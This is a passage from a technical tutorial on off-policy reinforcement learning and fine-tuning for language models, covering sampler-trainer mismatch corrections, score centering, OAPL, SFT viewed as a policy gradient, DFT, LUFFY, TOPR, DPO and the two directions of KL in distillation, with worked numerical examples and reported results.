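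Matching kernels between the sampler and trainer cannot remove policy lag, but it may make the lag easier to correct. Shen and colleagues describe a method based on this idea, REINFORCE Zero, from NVIDIA Research and the company Inferact. They divide the gap between sampler and trainer into policy lag and kernel mismatch. Lag changes the probabilities smoothly, so plain token ratios can handle it, while kernel mismatch fluctuates and persists despite the ratios. REINFORCE Zero therefore aligns the kernels, then applies token ratios without clipping them or rejecting samples.

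It trained stably for 20,000 updates. It learned at lags of 2 and 8 on mathematics and at a lag of 64 on tasks where an agent uses tools. Training steps ran at up to 2.40 times the rate of synchronous training. The synchronous run also used aligned kernels, so this comparison doesn't count any slowdown they cause. But even if ordinary kernels made the synchronous run 10% faster, the maximum speedup would still be more than twofold.

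### Removing the drift

Marek and Ryabinin of Together AI introduced score centering in September 2026. They start by asking why RL is so sensitive to mismatch when SFT is not. Developers routinely run SFT on text from an entirely different model, with no correction, and training stays stable.

The *score* in the name is the statistician's term for ∇log π, and has nothing to do with the grader. Take one position in the text, and let R be the reward of the finished answer. A standard identity for the average of a product splits the expected update in two:

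E_μ[ R ∇log π ] = E_μ[R] × E_μ[∇log π] + Cov_μ( R, ∇log π )

The covariance is the useful part because it depends on which tokens led to which rewards. Marek and Ryabinin call the other term *drift*. It is zero when the sampler and policy match, because E[∇log π] is then zero. Otherwise, the drift pushes the policy towards the sampler at a rate set by the average reward, even if no token was better than another.

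In the three-answer example, suppose the policy starts with the reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 for A, B and C, but a numerical fault makes the sampler write them 68.5%, 24.5% and 7% of the time. If every answer gets a reward of 1, there is nothing to learn. But the expected gradient on each logit is the sampler's probability minus the policy's, which gives −0.015, −0.005 and +0.020, so the policy moves slightly towards C. The developers then copy the new weights into the sampler, which again exaggerates C, and the next step moves the policy further. With the fault unchanged and a learning rate of 1, C reaches half of all answers after about 40 steps.

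SFT avoids this because its teacher is fixed, so the student eventually matches it. In RL, the sampler changes along with the policy, so the policy never matches it.

Subtracting the group's average reward shrinks the drift but doesn't remove it, because the advantages average zero over all answers to a prompt, but not at every point within the answers. After "Yes", the reference's average reward is 1.17, compared with 0.35 for the prompt as a whole. The average advantage after "Yes" is therefore 0.82, and the drift is multiplied by that amount.

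Score centering subtracts the drift directly. For each token, the loss becomes

L = −A ( log π(y_t) − Σ_v μ(v) log π(v) )

where A is the advantage, v runs over the vocabulary, and the code treats μ(v) as a constant. If every token has the same advantage, the expected gradient is now exactly zero. Untruncated token ratios also cancel the drift on average, but by multiplying the gradient by a random and sometimes very large number. Capping that number brings some of the drift back.

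The sum needs the sampler's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Storing these for Qwen3 takes about 608 KB per token, or 20 terabytes for 1,024 answers of 32,000 tokens. Marek and Ryabinin instead stored probabilities for only the sampler's 128 most likely tokens and filled in the rest from the trainer, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. This worked as well as the full sum, and run times were within 1% of those of the other methods.

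They compared the corrections on a shared objective, so that no method benefited from other tricks. They first added random noise to the sampler's weights while training a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3. Training with TIS was stable at the lowest noise level, but collapsed after about 180 steps at the middle level and 40 at the highest. Only score centering, alone or combined with truncation or masking, avoided collapse at the highest level. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 on mathematics with the sampler at progressively lower precision. At 8-bit floating point, no correction was necessary, and plain policy gradient reached 58% training accuracy. When the sampler's stored attention values were cut to 4-bit floating point, plain policy gradient collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and TIS 51%. In the harshest setting, score centering reached 30%, TIS 12%,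 and every other method less than 5%.

These settings are much harsher than those of a normal run. Marek and Ryabinin chose them because mild mismatch takes too many steps to show a difference, and they treat severe mismatch over hundreds of steps as a proxy for mild mismatch over many thousands. The proxy is reasonable if drift accumulates steadily, and it would help explain why one team found 8-bit sampling stable while Microsoft AI saw runs diverge at higher precision. But for a short run with small mismatch, their results give no reason to prefer score centering to TIS.

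When the sampler lagged behind the policy, receiving new weights only every 64 steps, score centering worked best combined with truncated or masked ratios. Training with PPO's or *DAPO*'s clipping also did not collapse under this lag, though it did when the sampler ran at low precision. Centering removes drift, but the remaining covariance still reflects the sampler's answers, which become less informative about the policy as it moves away from the sampler.

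*Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds a reverse KL penalty that measures the policy's distance from the sampler. The reference changes whenever the sampler gets new weights. Combined with truncated ratios, this penalty gave the best final scores on six agent tasks, including online shopping, games and software engineering. The score on AppWorld, a test of tool use, was 14.3% higher than with score centering alone, and the score on the game BabyAI was 9.9 times that of the best competing method. Agents benefit most because one different action changes everything they observe afterwards, so the sampler's data soon stops resembling what the policy would encounter.

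Bai and colleagues also found that untruncated ratios produced extreme gradients, which seems to contradict REINFORCE Zero. The results may differ because REINFORCE Zero uses kernels that remove numerical mismatch before it applies the ratios.

### Learning from old samples without ratios

Ritter and colleagues make no attempt to turn old samples into on-policy ones. Their method, *Optimal Advantage-based Policy Optimization with Lagged Inference policy* (OAPL), starts from the penalised objective with the sampler μ in place of the reference model. The best policy then has the familiar form, π*(y) = μ(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

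β ln( π*(y)/μ(y) ) = r(y) − V, where V = β ln E_{y∼μ}[ e^(r(y)/β) ]

V is an average over the sampler's own answers, so a group of them provides an estimate V̂. The equation must hold for every answer, whoever wrote it. OAPL therefore trains the policy to satisfy it on the answers at hand, by minimising

Σ_i ( β ln( π(y_i)/μ(y_i) ) − (r_i − V̂) )²

The gradient for one answer is 2β times the expression in the outer brackets, times ∇log π. At the first update, the policy and sampler are equal, so the logarithm is zero and the step is an ordinary policy gradient step with V̂ as the baseline. The gradient shrinks as the policy approaches the target and reverses if the policy overshoots, which clipping cannot do. The ratio appears only inside a logarithm, so an answer with a ratio of 55 adds about 4β to the expression and can't dominate the batch.

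With the three-answer reference as the sampler and β = 1, V is 0.56 and B's target log-ratio is 0.44. But an estimate of V from a small group can be far off. In the group A, A, B, C, the share of C is five times its probability under the reference, which gives V̂ = 1.11. B's target then becomes −0.11, so B, the correct answer, loses probability.

In practice, Ritter and colleagues used separate β coefficients in V̂ and in front of the log-ratio. They tried 1 and 5 for the first, and 0.01 and 0.001 for the second. The sampler and trainer do not need to communicate between refreshes of the sampler.

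On mathematics, OAPL was used to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, with the sampler refreshed every 50 updates. It beat GRPO with importance ratios on three sets of competition problems, although GRPO's samples were at most one update old. Entropy collapsed under GRPO but not under OAPL. OAPL training also stayed stable when the sampler was refreshed every 100 updates.

In the code experiment, Ritter and colleagues generated eight answers to every prompt in the training set of DeepCoder, an open 14-billion-parameter coding model that its developers trained with a version of GRPO. They dropped the prompts with no correct answer and trained DeepCoder's starting model on the rest for about 400 updates without refreshing the sampler. They then generated one more dataset, from 4,000 prompts, and trained on it four times. The resulting model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder on 279 programming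 problems. Its training used about 200,000 generated answers, compared with 650,000 for DeepCoder.

Some of that margin is uncertain. DeepCoder's early answers had a shorter length limit, and counting each of those as half an answer lowers its total to 580,000. Ritter and colleagues chose the best of four checkpoints using the same benchmark they report. They could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score, so they compared with their own lower measurement. They also did not run GRPO at a lag of 50, so the mathematics results don't show that importance ratios fail there. REINFORCE Zero's run at a lag of 64 suggests that importance ratios don't necessarily fail at such lags.

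### Caution as a by-product

The derivation of OAPL does not explain why two coefficients should work better than one. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*, found the reason in the baseline. Write ρ for π(y)/μ(y) and A for the reward minus whatever baseline the code uses. They proved that the policy at which the squared loss settles satisfies

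ln ρ + τρ = A/β

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the baseline is exactly V, then τ = 0 and the target is the exponential one. A lower baseline makes τ positive. High-reward answers then gain much less than under the exponential formula, and Sakhi and colleagues call such a target *pessimistic*, because it places less trust in the best-looking samples. A higher baseline makes τ negative, and the target becomes even more aggressive than the exponential. In an on-policy gradient the baseline affects only the noise, but here it changes what the policy is aiming at.

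Estimating V from a finite group puts τ on the negative side, however carefully the code follows the formula. With a large coefficient inside V̂, as Ritter and colleagues had, V̂ is close to the plain group average. That is a lower baseline, and τ turns positive. Sakhi and colleagues recommend going there directly, with one coefficient and the advantage

A = r − group average + β

In the three-answer example with β = 0.5 and exact averages, the targets are:

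| Target | A | B | C | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (baseline V) | 0.133 | 0.350 | 0.517 | −0.17 |
| Pessimistic (average reward minus β) | 0.454 | 0.403 | 0.143 | 0.26 |

C is rare in the sampler's output and has the highest measured reward, so the pessimistic target restrains it the most. The chi-squared penalty has a similar effect. When τ = 1, the left side of the equation is the expression that χPO uses in place of the log-ratio.

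Sakhi and colleagues tested both baselines on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with groups of four answers. At a lag of 32, the pessimistic baseline was stable for β from 0.1 down to 0.001, while OAPL's entropy collapsed for small β. The pessimistic baseline also kept a higher reward at lags of up to 256. These experiments support the explanation, but because they used OAPL with a single coefficient, they don't show that the pessimistic baseline beats OAPL as Ritter and colleagues ran it.

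*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) derives GRPO's group-based policy gradient without assuming that the samples came from the policy being trained. It concludes that off-policy training needs regularised updates and a deliberate choice of which data to weight.

### What to log

The sampler should record the log-probability of every token it writes and the version of the weights it used. The code can compute several useful numbers from these records and the trainer's own log-probabilities.

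| Quantity | How to compute it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| KL between sampler and trainer | Average of ln(μ/π) over the sampler's tokens | Stays above zero just after a refresh, or keeps rising |
| Largest token ratios | Maximum and 99.9th percentile of π/μ | Grow while the average stays near 1 |
| Effective sample size | (Σ w)² / Σ w², with the weights the loss uses before any cap | Falls to a small share of the batch |
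| Tokens clipped, truncated or masked | Share of all tokens | A large share at the first update |
| Gradient size | Norm before any limit | Isolated spikes |

The KL that remains just after a refresh comes from the software. The drop from its value just before the refresh comes from lag, and more frequent refreshes reduce only this part.

The effective sample size (ESS) can be high even when the batch misses most of what the policy now writes. Suppose the policy has moved to the β = 0.5 optimum while the sampler is still the original reference. A batch of eight answers then has a 6% chance of containing only A. In that case all eight weights are equal, so the ESS is 8, the maximum, although the policy now writes other answers 87% of the time. The problem shows up in the average weight, which is 0.19 when it should be near 1.

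vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) describes what a collapse looked like in a training run of the open model GLM-5.2 at the company Fireworks. The KL between trainer and sampler was only about 0.013, but clipping discarded roughly 45% of the tokens, and the reward collapsed at around step 20. With bit-for-bit agreement between the two programs, clipping discarded nothing and the run stayed stable. If the 0.013 is a figure per token, as is usual in such logs, it adds up to 52 nats over 4,000 tokens.

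A run can have a normal KL and still be going wrong, because mismatch can distort the balance between rewarded and penalised tokens before the KL estimate changes. Logging the ratios separately for positive and negative advantages helps. Entropy can rise or fall as training fails. In Sakhi and colleagues' tests with old samples, models trained with OAPL sometimes collapsed to near-identical answers and sometimes became steadily more random, and both hurt the reward.

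## Training on text written by people or by another model

The corrections in the previous section assume that the sampler is a near copy of the policy and that the probability of every token it generated was recorded. Neither assumption holds when the text comes from a person or an unrelated model. Developers still routinely train on such text, mostly with SFT, which is a policy-gradient method without these corrections.

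### SFT as a policy gradient

Given N demonstrations y_i, SFT minimises

L = −(1/N) Σ_i log π(y_i)

The SFT loss is the surrogate loss −(1/N) Σ A_i log π(y_i) with every advantage set to 1 and no importance ratio. On the policy's own samples, its expected gradient would be zero because the advantage is constant. SFT changes the model only because the writer's distribution differs from the policy's, so in score-centering terms its whole gradient is drift.

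Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrote the gradient as an average over the policy's own text. For a prompt with one demonstration y*,

∇log π(y*) = E_{y∼π}[ (1[y = y*] / π(y)) ∇log π(y) ]

where 1[y = y*] is 1 if the model reproduces the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. SFT is therefore equivalent to an on-policy update that gives the demonstration a reward of 1/π(y*) and everything else zero. In the three-answer example, the implied reward is 1.43 for a demonstration of A, 4 for B and 20 for C. *GFT* (2026) repeats the derivation and calls SFT a degenerate form of RL with an extremely sparse reward.

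SFT pushes harder on less likely text, but the push on a logit can never exceed 1. Here, a demonstration of C pushes C's logit up by 0.95, about three times the 0.30 push that a demonstration of A gives A's logit. The implied reward for unlikely text is large, but it only cancels out how rarely the policy would write that text, because SFT trains on supplied demonstrations instead of samples from the policy. Wu and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they conclude that SFT produces excessively large gradients on unlikely text.

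### A writer who gives every answer equally often

Suppose a writer gives A, B and C a third of the time each, and the grader scores them 0, 1 and 2 as before. The writer's average reward is 1, so with that as the baseline the advantages are −1, 0 and +1. The policy still has the reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The importance ratios π/μ are then 2.1 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.15 for C. Here is the expected update on each logit:

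| Update | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (every advantage 1, no ratio) | −0.367 | 0.083 | 0.283 |
| Reward minus 1, no ratio | −0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Reward minus 1, with the ratios | −0.245 | 0.1625 | 0.0825 |

The ratios restore the on-policy gradient, in which the correct answer B rises fastest. Without them, B gets no push and C, the answer that exploits the grader, gets the largest, because C is common in the writer's text even though the policy rarely produces it.

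SFT stops changing the policy once it matches the writer, with a probability of one third for each output. By then the average measured reward has risen from 0.35 to 1, and the true quality has fallen from 0.20 to 0. The values in the second row stay the same however far the policy moves, so training with them has no such stopping point and keeps pushing down the probability of A long after the policy has stopped writing it.

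Using the ratios can prevent the model from learning from text it is unlikely to write. Suppose a person writes a correct 500-token solution, and the policy gives each token half the probability that the person did. The ratio for the whole solution is 0.5⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵¹, so the solution has almost no effect on training. That is the right estimate of the on-policy gradient, since the policy would almost never write this solution and its current expected reward barely depends on it. But the developer probably collected the solution because the model couldn't write it. Leaving out the ratios entirely lets the model learn from the solution, but it also moves the model towards the writer's text whether or not that text suits the model.

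### Why the writer's probabilities are missing

The probability μ(y) is unknown for human text because a dataset usually has one answer per prompt, from which we can tell almost nothing about how likely the person was to write it. Developers could train a model to imitate the writers and use its probabilities, but those are least reliable on unusual text, where the ratio matters most.

Text from another model has a true μ(y), but published datasets often leave it out. The two models may also split text into different tokens, so their token probabilities don't line up. (If the full token probabilities are available, the student can match them directly, as the next section describes.)

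The usual substitute for the unknown probability in the importance weight's denominator is a constant. *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (Pang and He, 2020) treats each of its N demonstrations as having probability 1/N. Dividing by a constant only rescales the learning rate, so the policy's own probability π serves as the weight. Another choice is to use a reference model's probability as the denominator.

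### Weighting demonstrations by the model's own probability

Pang and He's algorithm, GOLD (generation by off-policy learning from demonstrations), was an early method that treated training on SFT data as off-policy RL. It starts from an SFT model and multiplies each demonstration token's gradient by the model's probability for that token, with an optional floor of up to 0.2 on the multiplier. The simplest version gives every demonstration a reward of 1. Two others base the reward on the SFT model's probabilities, which they use to estimate how likely a person was to write each token.

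On a task of writing questions about a passage, the best version of GOLD raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human-written answer, from 14.23 to 16.10. The version with a constant reward reached 14.96, so the weighting alone accounts for about two fifths of the gain. However, perplexity on held-out human text rose from 29 to 158. A perplexity of 29 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 29 equally likely tokens. Perplexity rose because GOLD puts most of the weight on tokens the model already considers likely and little on the rest. The model therefore writes good questions more reliably but covers fewer of the questions people would write.

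Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), the method of Wu and colleagues, uses the loss

−Σ_t π(y_t) log π(y_t)

with gradients blocked through the first factor. Its gradient is −Σ ∇π(y_t), so it raises the probability of each token where SFT raises the logarithm. This is the same token update as GOLD with a constant reward and no floor, but applied directly to models that haven't been through SFT on the task.

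If the writer gives A, B and C equally often, DFT has no effect, because the average gradient is a third of ∇(π(A) + π(B) + π(C)) and that sum is always 1. If the writer gives only B and C, half the time each, SFT raises their logits by 0.25 and 0.45, while DFT raises them by 0.0875 and 0.0175. DFT favours the demonstration to which the model already gives a higher probability. This helps if unlikely demonstrations are mostly mistakes or quirks of style, and hurts if they contain what the model needs to learn.

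The experiments fit this pattern. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 worked solutions and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems. Average accuracy was 15.9% before training, 18.0% after SFT and 31.6% after DFT. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6% and DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Weighting by the probability of the whole solution instead of each token gave 15.8% on mathematics, no better than the untrained model, because those probabilities are tiny.

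Some of DFT's gain in mathematics may come from concentrating the model's probability on fewer tokens. Wu and colleagues sampled test answers at temperature 1, where a model with spread-out probabilities often picks poor tokens. Sampling widened GOLD's lead over SFT in Pang and He's results, from 1.9 BLEU points when both models always chose their most likely token to 5.3 points when they sampled from the top 20.

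### Lower bounds and anchors

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, analysed these weights using the fact that x ≥ 1 + ln x for any positive x. Applied to the importance ratio, with rewards of 0 or 1, it gives

E_{y∼μ}[ (π(y)/μ(y)) r(y) ] ≥ E_{y∼μ}[ r(y) ln π(y) ] + a constant

The left side is the expected reward if the writer can produce every answer the policy can. SFT maximises the first term on the right when every demonstration is a rewarded text. SFT therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward, but the bound becomes looser as the policy moves away from the writer.

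Importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), which Chongli Qin and Jost Tobias Springenberg proposed in 2025, tightens the bound by reweighting the demonstrations. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the weight on each token as π/π_ref, with clipping values of 0.2 and 1.8. If the reference is the starting model, every weight begins at 1, as in SFT, and grows for tokens whose probability has risen. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, DFT beat iw-SFT on four of five models, by 1.3 to 4.2 points, and lost by 2.5 points on the fifth. They ran iw-SFT for one epoch, so the comparison may understate how well it performs.

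Zhu and colleagues found that DFT can drift a long way from the starting model. Tokens that become more likely get more weight, which makes them more likely still, and DFT loses little by abandoning a demonstration token altogether. SFT's loss would become infinite in that case. Their remedy adds 0.05 times the forward KL from the starting model. With 10,000 training examples, the average scores were:

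| Method | Medical questions, Llama 2 7B | Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| SFT | 33.4 | 16.7 |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 31.0 | 16.8 |
| DFT | 29.2 | 27.8 |
| DFT with a KL penalty | 42.0 | 28.8 |

The penalty helped DFT much more than SFT, which suggests that it corrected a weakness specific to DFT's weights. With 100,000 medical examples, DFT scored 38.1 without the penalty, ahead of SFT at 35.7, so its failure on factual material also depends on the amount of data.

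### Mixing in a stronger model's solutions

The methods so far don't use text written by the policy. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced LUFFY, which combines the policy's own text with text from another model. For each mathematics problem, they grouped one correct solution by DeepSeek-R1 with seven attempts by the model in training, then subtracted the group's average reward from the reward for each solution.

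If all seven attempts fail, the average is 1/8 and the outside solution gets an advantage of 0.875. If four succeed, its advantage is 0.375, and if all seven succeed, its advantage is zero. The model therefore imitates the outside solution to a problem less as it learns to solve that problem itself.

Yan and colleagues set μ to 1 for the outside solution, partly to avoid the mismatch between tokenisers. That leaves π as the weight, as in GOLD and DFT, and entropy collapsed faster than in on-policy RL, because training reinforced the tokens on which the two models already agreed. They therefore replaced π in the objective with π/(π + 0.1), which changes the weight on ∇log π to 0.1π/(π + 0.1)². The table compares the weights before multiplying by the advantage:

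| Token's probability under the policy | SFT | GOLD without a floor, and DFT | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

LUFFY gives the most weight to tokens to which the model assigns a low but not negligible probability. The constant 0.1 is a tuned value. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which used LUFFY as a baseline, tried 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 and kept 0.1.

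With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Yan and colleagues reported an average of 50.1 on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 45.5 for on-policy RL and 48.2 for SFT followed by RL. Researchers reported similar advantages over SFT for several later methods that mix the two kinds of training.

In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced much of this advantage to two bugs in the SFT baselines. Both affected code that processes a batch in pieces. In DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, a bug introduced in September 2024 passed only the first piece's gradient to optimisers running on the CPU. The second bug, in OpenRLHF, averaged the loss over each piece separately and had a smaller effect.

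| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics average |
|---|---|
| SFT, as Yan and colleagues reported | 44.1 |
| SFT, corrected | 52.2 |
| SFT then RL, as Yan and colleagues reported | 48.2 |
| SFT then RL, corrected | 57.0 |
| LUFFY, as Yan and colleagues reported | 50.1 |
| LUFFY, as Limozin and colleagues reproduced it | 46.3 |

The corrected SFT model beats LUFFY before any RL. The bugs don't explain the whole difference between the two groups' SFT results, though. On a subset of tests, Limozin and colleagues got 48.3 with both bugs left in and 54.0 with both fixed. Yan and colleagues' SFT scores on the same tests average 44.4, about four points below the result with both bugs, and that gap is unexplained. Limozin and colleagues reproduced LUFFY only once because of the computing it required.

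With Llama-3.1-8B, which saw less mathematics in pre-training, corrected SFT followed by RL averaged 43.7, and the best published mixed method averaged 21.5. The case for SFT followed by RL is weaker outside mathematics. On three tests of science and general knowledge, the corrected version scored 59.9, and one mixed method had a reported score of 62.5. On present evidence, developers with good outside solutions should try SFT followed by RL before a more complicated mixture. The DeepSpeed bug does not affect the DFT results above, since Wu and colleagues ran SFT in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed.

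### Pushing down someone else's bad answers

Outside data may include answers that a grader has marked wrong as well as good demonstrations, and a model can be trained to make the wrong answers less likely. This is safe in on-policy training, because a bad answer is sampled less often as its probability falls. A fixed dataset keeps supplying the answer even after the model has almost stopped producing it. The optimiser can then lower the loss without limit by reducing the answer's probability further, and because the weights are shared, these updates also damage the model's predictions on other text.

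Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, treat good and bad answers differently. Their method, TOPR, uses these weights:

good answer: 1

bad answer: min( π(y)/μ(y), 1 )

TOPR applies the SFT update to good answers, so the model can learn one even if it currently gives that answer very low probability. For bad answers, TOPR weights the update by a truncated importance ratio, which shrinks as the policy becomes less likely to write them. In the three-answer example, A's ratio starts at 2.1 and the cap reduces it to 1, so the first step is the same as without correction. By the time A's probability has fallen to 0.033, its ratio is 0.1 and the update is a tenth of its uncorrected size. TOPR does not stop the model from learning C, because the grader marks C as good.

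Le Roux and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each GSM8K training problem from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and trained for one pass over them, with rewards of +1 and −1 and no KL penalty. Plain REINFORCE improved at first but then collapsed, and most of its final answers had no readable result. PPO made little progress because most samples soon left its clipping range. TOPR kept improving and did best. Training only on the correct solutions was stable but clearly worse, which shows that the wrong solutions contained useful information.

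Full importance ratios did as well as TOPR in the default setting, where a tight limit on gradient size hid the effect of their variance. When Le Roux and colleagues loosened that limit and made 60% of the data negative, training with full ratios raised the share of unreadable answers from 12% to 31%, while TOPR still improved on the starting model.

The baseline also has a different effect with outside data. Le Roux and colleagues proved that in uncorrected REINFORCE, a positive baseline pushes the policy away from the sampler and a negative one pulls it closer. With rewards of ±1, the baseline also changes the relative weight of correct and wrong answers. If half the answers are correct, a baseline of 0.7 gives correct ones a weight of 0.3 and wrong ones 1.7, as if only 15% of the data were correct. Accuracy was highest when this effective share was 10% to 20%, so the usual baseline, the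 average reward, was not the best one for this data.

Most of these experiments used the model's own earlier samples. TOPR needs μ(y) to gradually reduce the weight of bad answers, but μ(y) isn't available for human text. The cautious choice is then to discard the bad answers or pair them with better ones.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs. It starts from the formula for π*, the best policy under the KL penalty, and solves it for the reward:

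r(y) = β ln( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β ln Z

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, so the normalising constant Z cancels. If people preferred answer a to answer b, DPO computes the margin

m = β ln( π(a)/π_ref(a) ) − β ln( π(b)/π_ref(b) )

and minimises −ln( 1/(1 + e^(−m)) ). This fits a reward model in which the policy itself supplies the rewards. There is no sampling during training and no importance ratio, so anyone may have written the two answers.

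DPO has the same optimum as RL with the KL penalty if there are enough comparisons of all the answers, the annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and the network can represent π*. For A and B with β = 1, the loss is lowest when the margin is 1, which multiplies B's odds against A by 2.72. A pair's effect on the gradient shrinks as its margin grows, so DPO avoids the runaway loss of uncorrected REINFORCE.

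Real datasets are much sparser. If a pair has a single label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and β no longer sets a stopping point. The loss also depends only on the margin, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as Le Roux and colleagues point out. Suppose the dataset compares only A and B, with B preferred, and training lowers A from 0.70 to 0.07 and B from 0.25 to 0.20. With β = 1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.12, but the probability of C rises to 0.73. This can happen because all the answers share the language model's weights; it would not happen if each answer had its own logit. One remedy, described in Lambert's *Lecture 10*, is to add an SFT loss on the preferred answer to keep its probability high.

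### Fixed pairs or fresh samples

In 2024, Yunhao Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared offline preference training, which uses fixed data, with online training, which uses fresh samples. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online methods produced better text, and this advantage remained with larger policies. Policies trained offline were better at telling which of two answers people would prefer, but worse at writing good answers.

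A later comparison on mathematics by Wu and colleagues suggests that the choice of loss also matters. For the offline methods, they sampled four answers to each of 100,000 questions from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, only once and before training it further.

| Method | Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fixed pairs of right and wrong answers | 23.2% |
| SFT | Fixed correct answers | 24.0% |
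| PPO | Fresh samples | 28.7% |
| GRPO | Fresh samples | 32.0% |
| DFT | Fixed correct answers | 35.4% |

DPO did worse than both online methods, but DFT beat them using text sampled only once. Wu and colleagues didn't match the methods for KL or compute, and testing at temperature 1 may again have favoured DFT. In Le Roux and colleagues' experiments, TOPR also beat DPO on the same fixed samples. DPO's poor results are therefore weak evidence against offline training in general. But whatever the loss, fixed data contains no information about mistakes the policy starts making later. Sampling new pairs from the current policy, as online DPO does, fixes this.

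### When outside text is necessary

On-policy RL can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes writes. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a success 0.8% of the time. In a batch of 128 such problems, about one provides any signal. Yan and colleagues saw the extreme case with Llama-3.1-8B. On-policy RL worked on easier problems, but on a harder set its training reward fell to zero, while LUFFY's rose steadily.

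SFT on outside solutions removes this obstacle faster. In Limozin and colleagues' runs with the same model, RL after SFT began with a training reward of about 60%, while the mixed methods started near zero and improved slowly. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 50 steps of RL after SFT, a tenth of the full run, were enough to beat every mixed method on mathematics.

Another option is to give the model only the beginning of an outside solution and let it write the rest, as *Reuse your FLOPs* and the earlier Prefix-RFT do. Suppose a solution has ten hard steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time. It completes all ten about six times in a million, but if it starts after the seventh step, it succeeds 2.7% of the time, and a group of eight attempts has about a 20% chance of containing a success. If the gradient covers only the tokens the model wrote, the calculation doesn't require the outside writer's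 probabilities. The model still has to learn the earlier steps, so the prefixes have to get shorter during training or the loss has to include some imitation of them.

A developer can find out which case applies before training by sampling perhaps 64 answers to each prompt. Prompts with some successes are suitable for on-policy RL without changes. For prompts with none, it is worth obtaining solutions from people or another model and checking that the grader accepts a correct answer. If the model already succeeds on most prompts, SFT on text from these sources helps less and may make the model lose some of its earlier abilities.

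## Matching another model's distribution: the two directions of KL

So far the reference model has usually been a copy of the starting model, and the KL penalty has kept the policy close to it. The reference can also be a target for the policy to imitate, such as a stronger model or the people who wrote a dataset. When the target is a model, developers call the training *distillation*, the target the *teacher*, and the policy the *student*.

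The KL from a target model has the same formula as the KL from a copy of the starting model, but it affects training differently. At the first update, the KL from the starting model and its gradient are both zero, while the KL from a target is large and already pulls the policy towards the target. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) measured the gap on text that untrained students wrote. The students gave their own tokens an average probability of about 80%, while the teachers gave the same tokens about 20%. A rising KL is normal when the reference is the starting model, but a rising KL from a target means that training is failing.

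The role of the coefficient β also depends on whether there is a task reward. With a task reward, the best policy is π_T(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where π_T is the teacher, so β controls how far the student moves from the teacher to gain reward. Without one, the best policy is the teacher for every β, and β only rescales the gradient.

### What each source lets a developer compute

Let T(y) be the probability that the source gives to text y. The forward KL splits into two parts:

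KL(T‖π) = −(entropy of T) − Σ_y T(y) ln π(y)

The second part is the average of −ln π(y) over texts the writer produced, which is the SFT loss. The entropy does not depend on the policy's weights, so SFT minimises the forward KL from the writer without needing the writer's probabilities. Someone who has only the texts and the loss still does not know the size of the KL, because the loss also includes the writer's entropy. For the writer in the previous section who gives A, B and C equally often, the SFT loss starts at 1.58 and cannot fall below the entropy of 1.10, so the KL starts at 0.48.

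The reverse KL averages ln(π(y)/T(y)) over texts that the policy wrote, so computing it requires T(y) for those texts. Nobody knows T(y) when T is the distribution of human text, and Cohen and colleagues pointed out that a policy close to a model that imitates people is not necessarily close to the people themselves.

If the target is another model, the options depend on how much access the developer has to it. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) uses two large models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, as text generators, without access to their weights, token scores or hidden reasoning. Only the forward KL is available in that case.

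| What the developer can get | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Text by people | Up to a constant | Not available |
| Text by a model, without probabilities | Up to a constant | Not available |
| The teacher's log-probability for any given token | Estimate from the teacher's text | Estimate from the student's text |
| The teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary | Exact at each position | Exact at each position |

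The last two rows normally require the teacher and student to split text into the same tokens, so Piskorz and colleagues took each pair from the same model family.

A common compromise between the last two rows is to use only the most likely tokens. Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B models 40x faster with TRL* explains that the forward KL then needs the teacher's top tokens, while the reverse KL needs the student's top tokens and the teacher's probabilities for them. A service that reports only the teacher's top tokens is therefore enough to approximate the forward KL, but for the reverse KL it may omit the teacher's probabilities for some of the student's top tokens.

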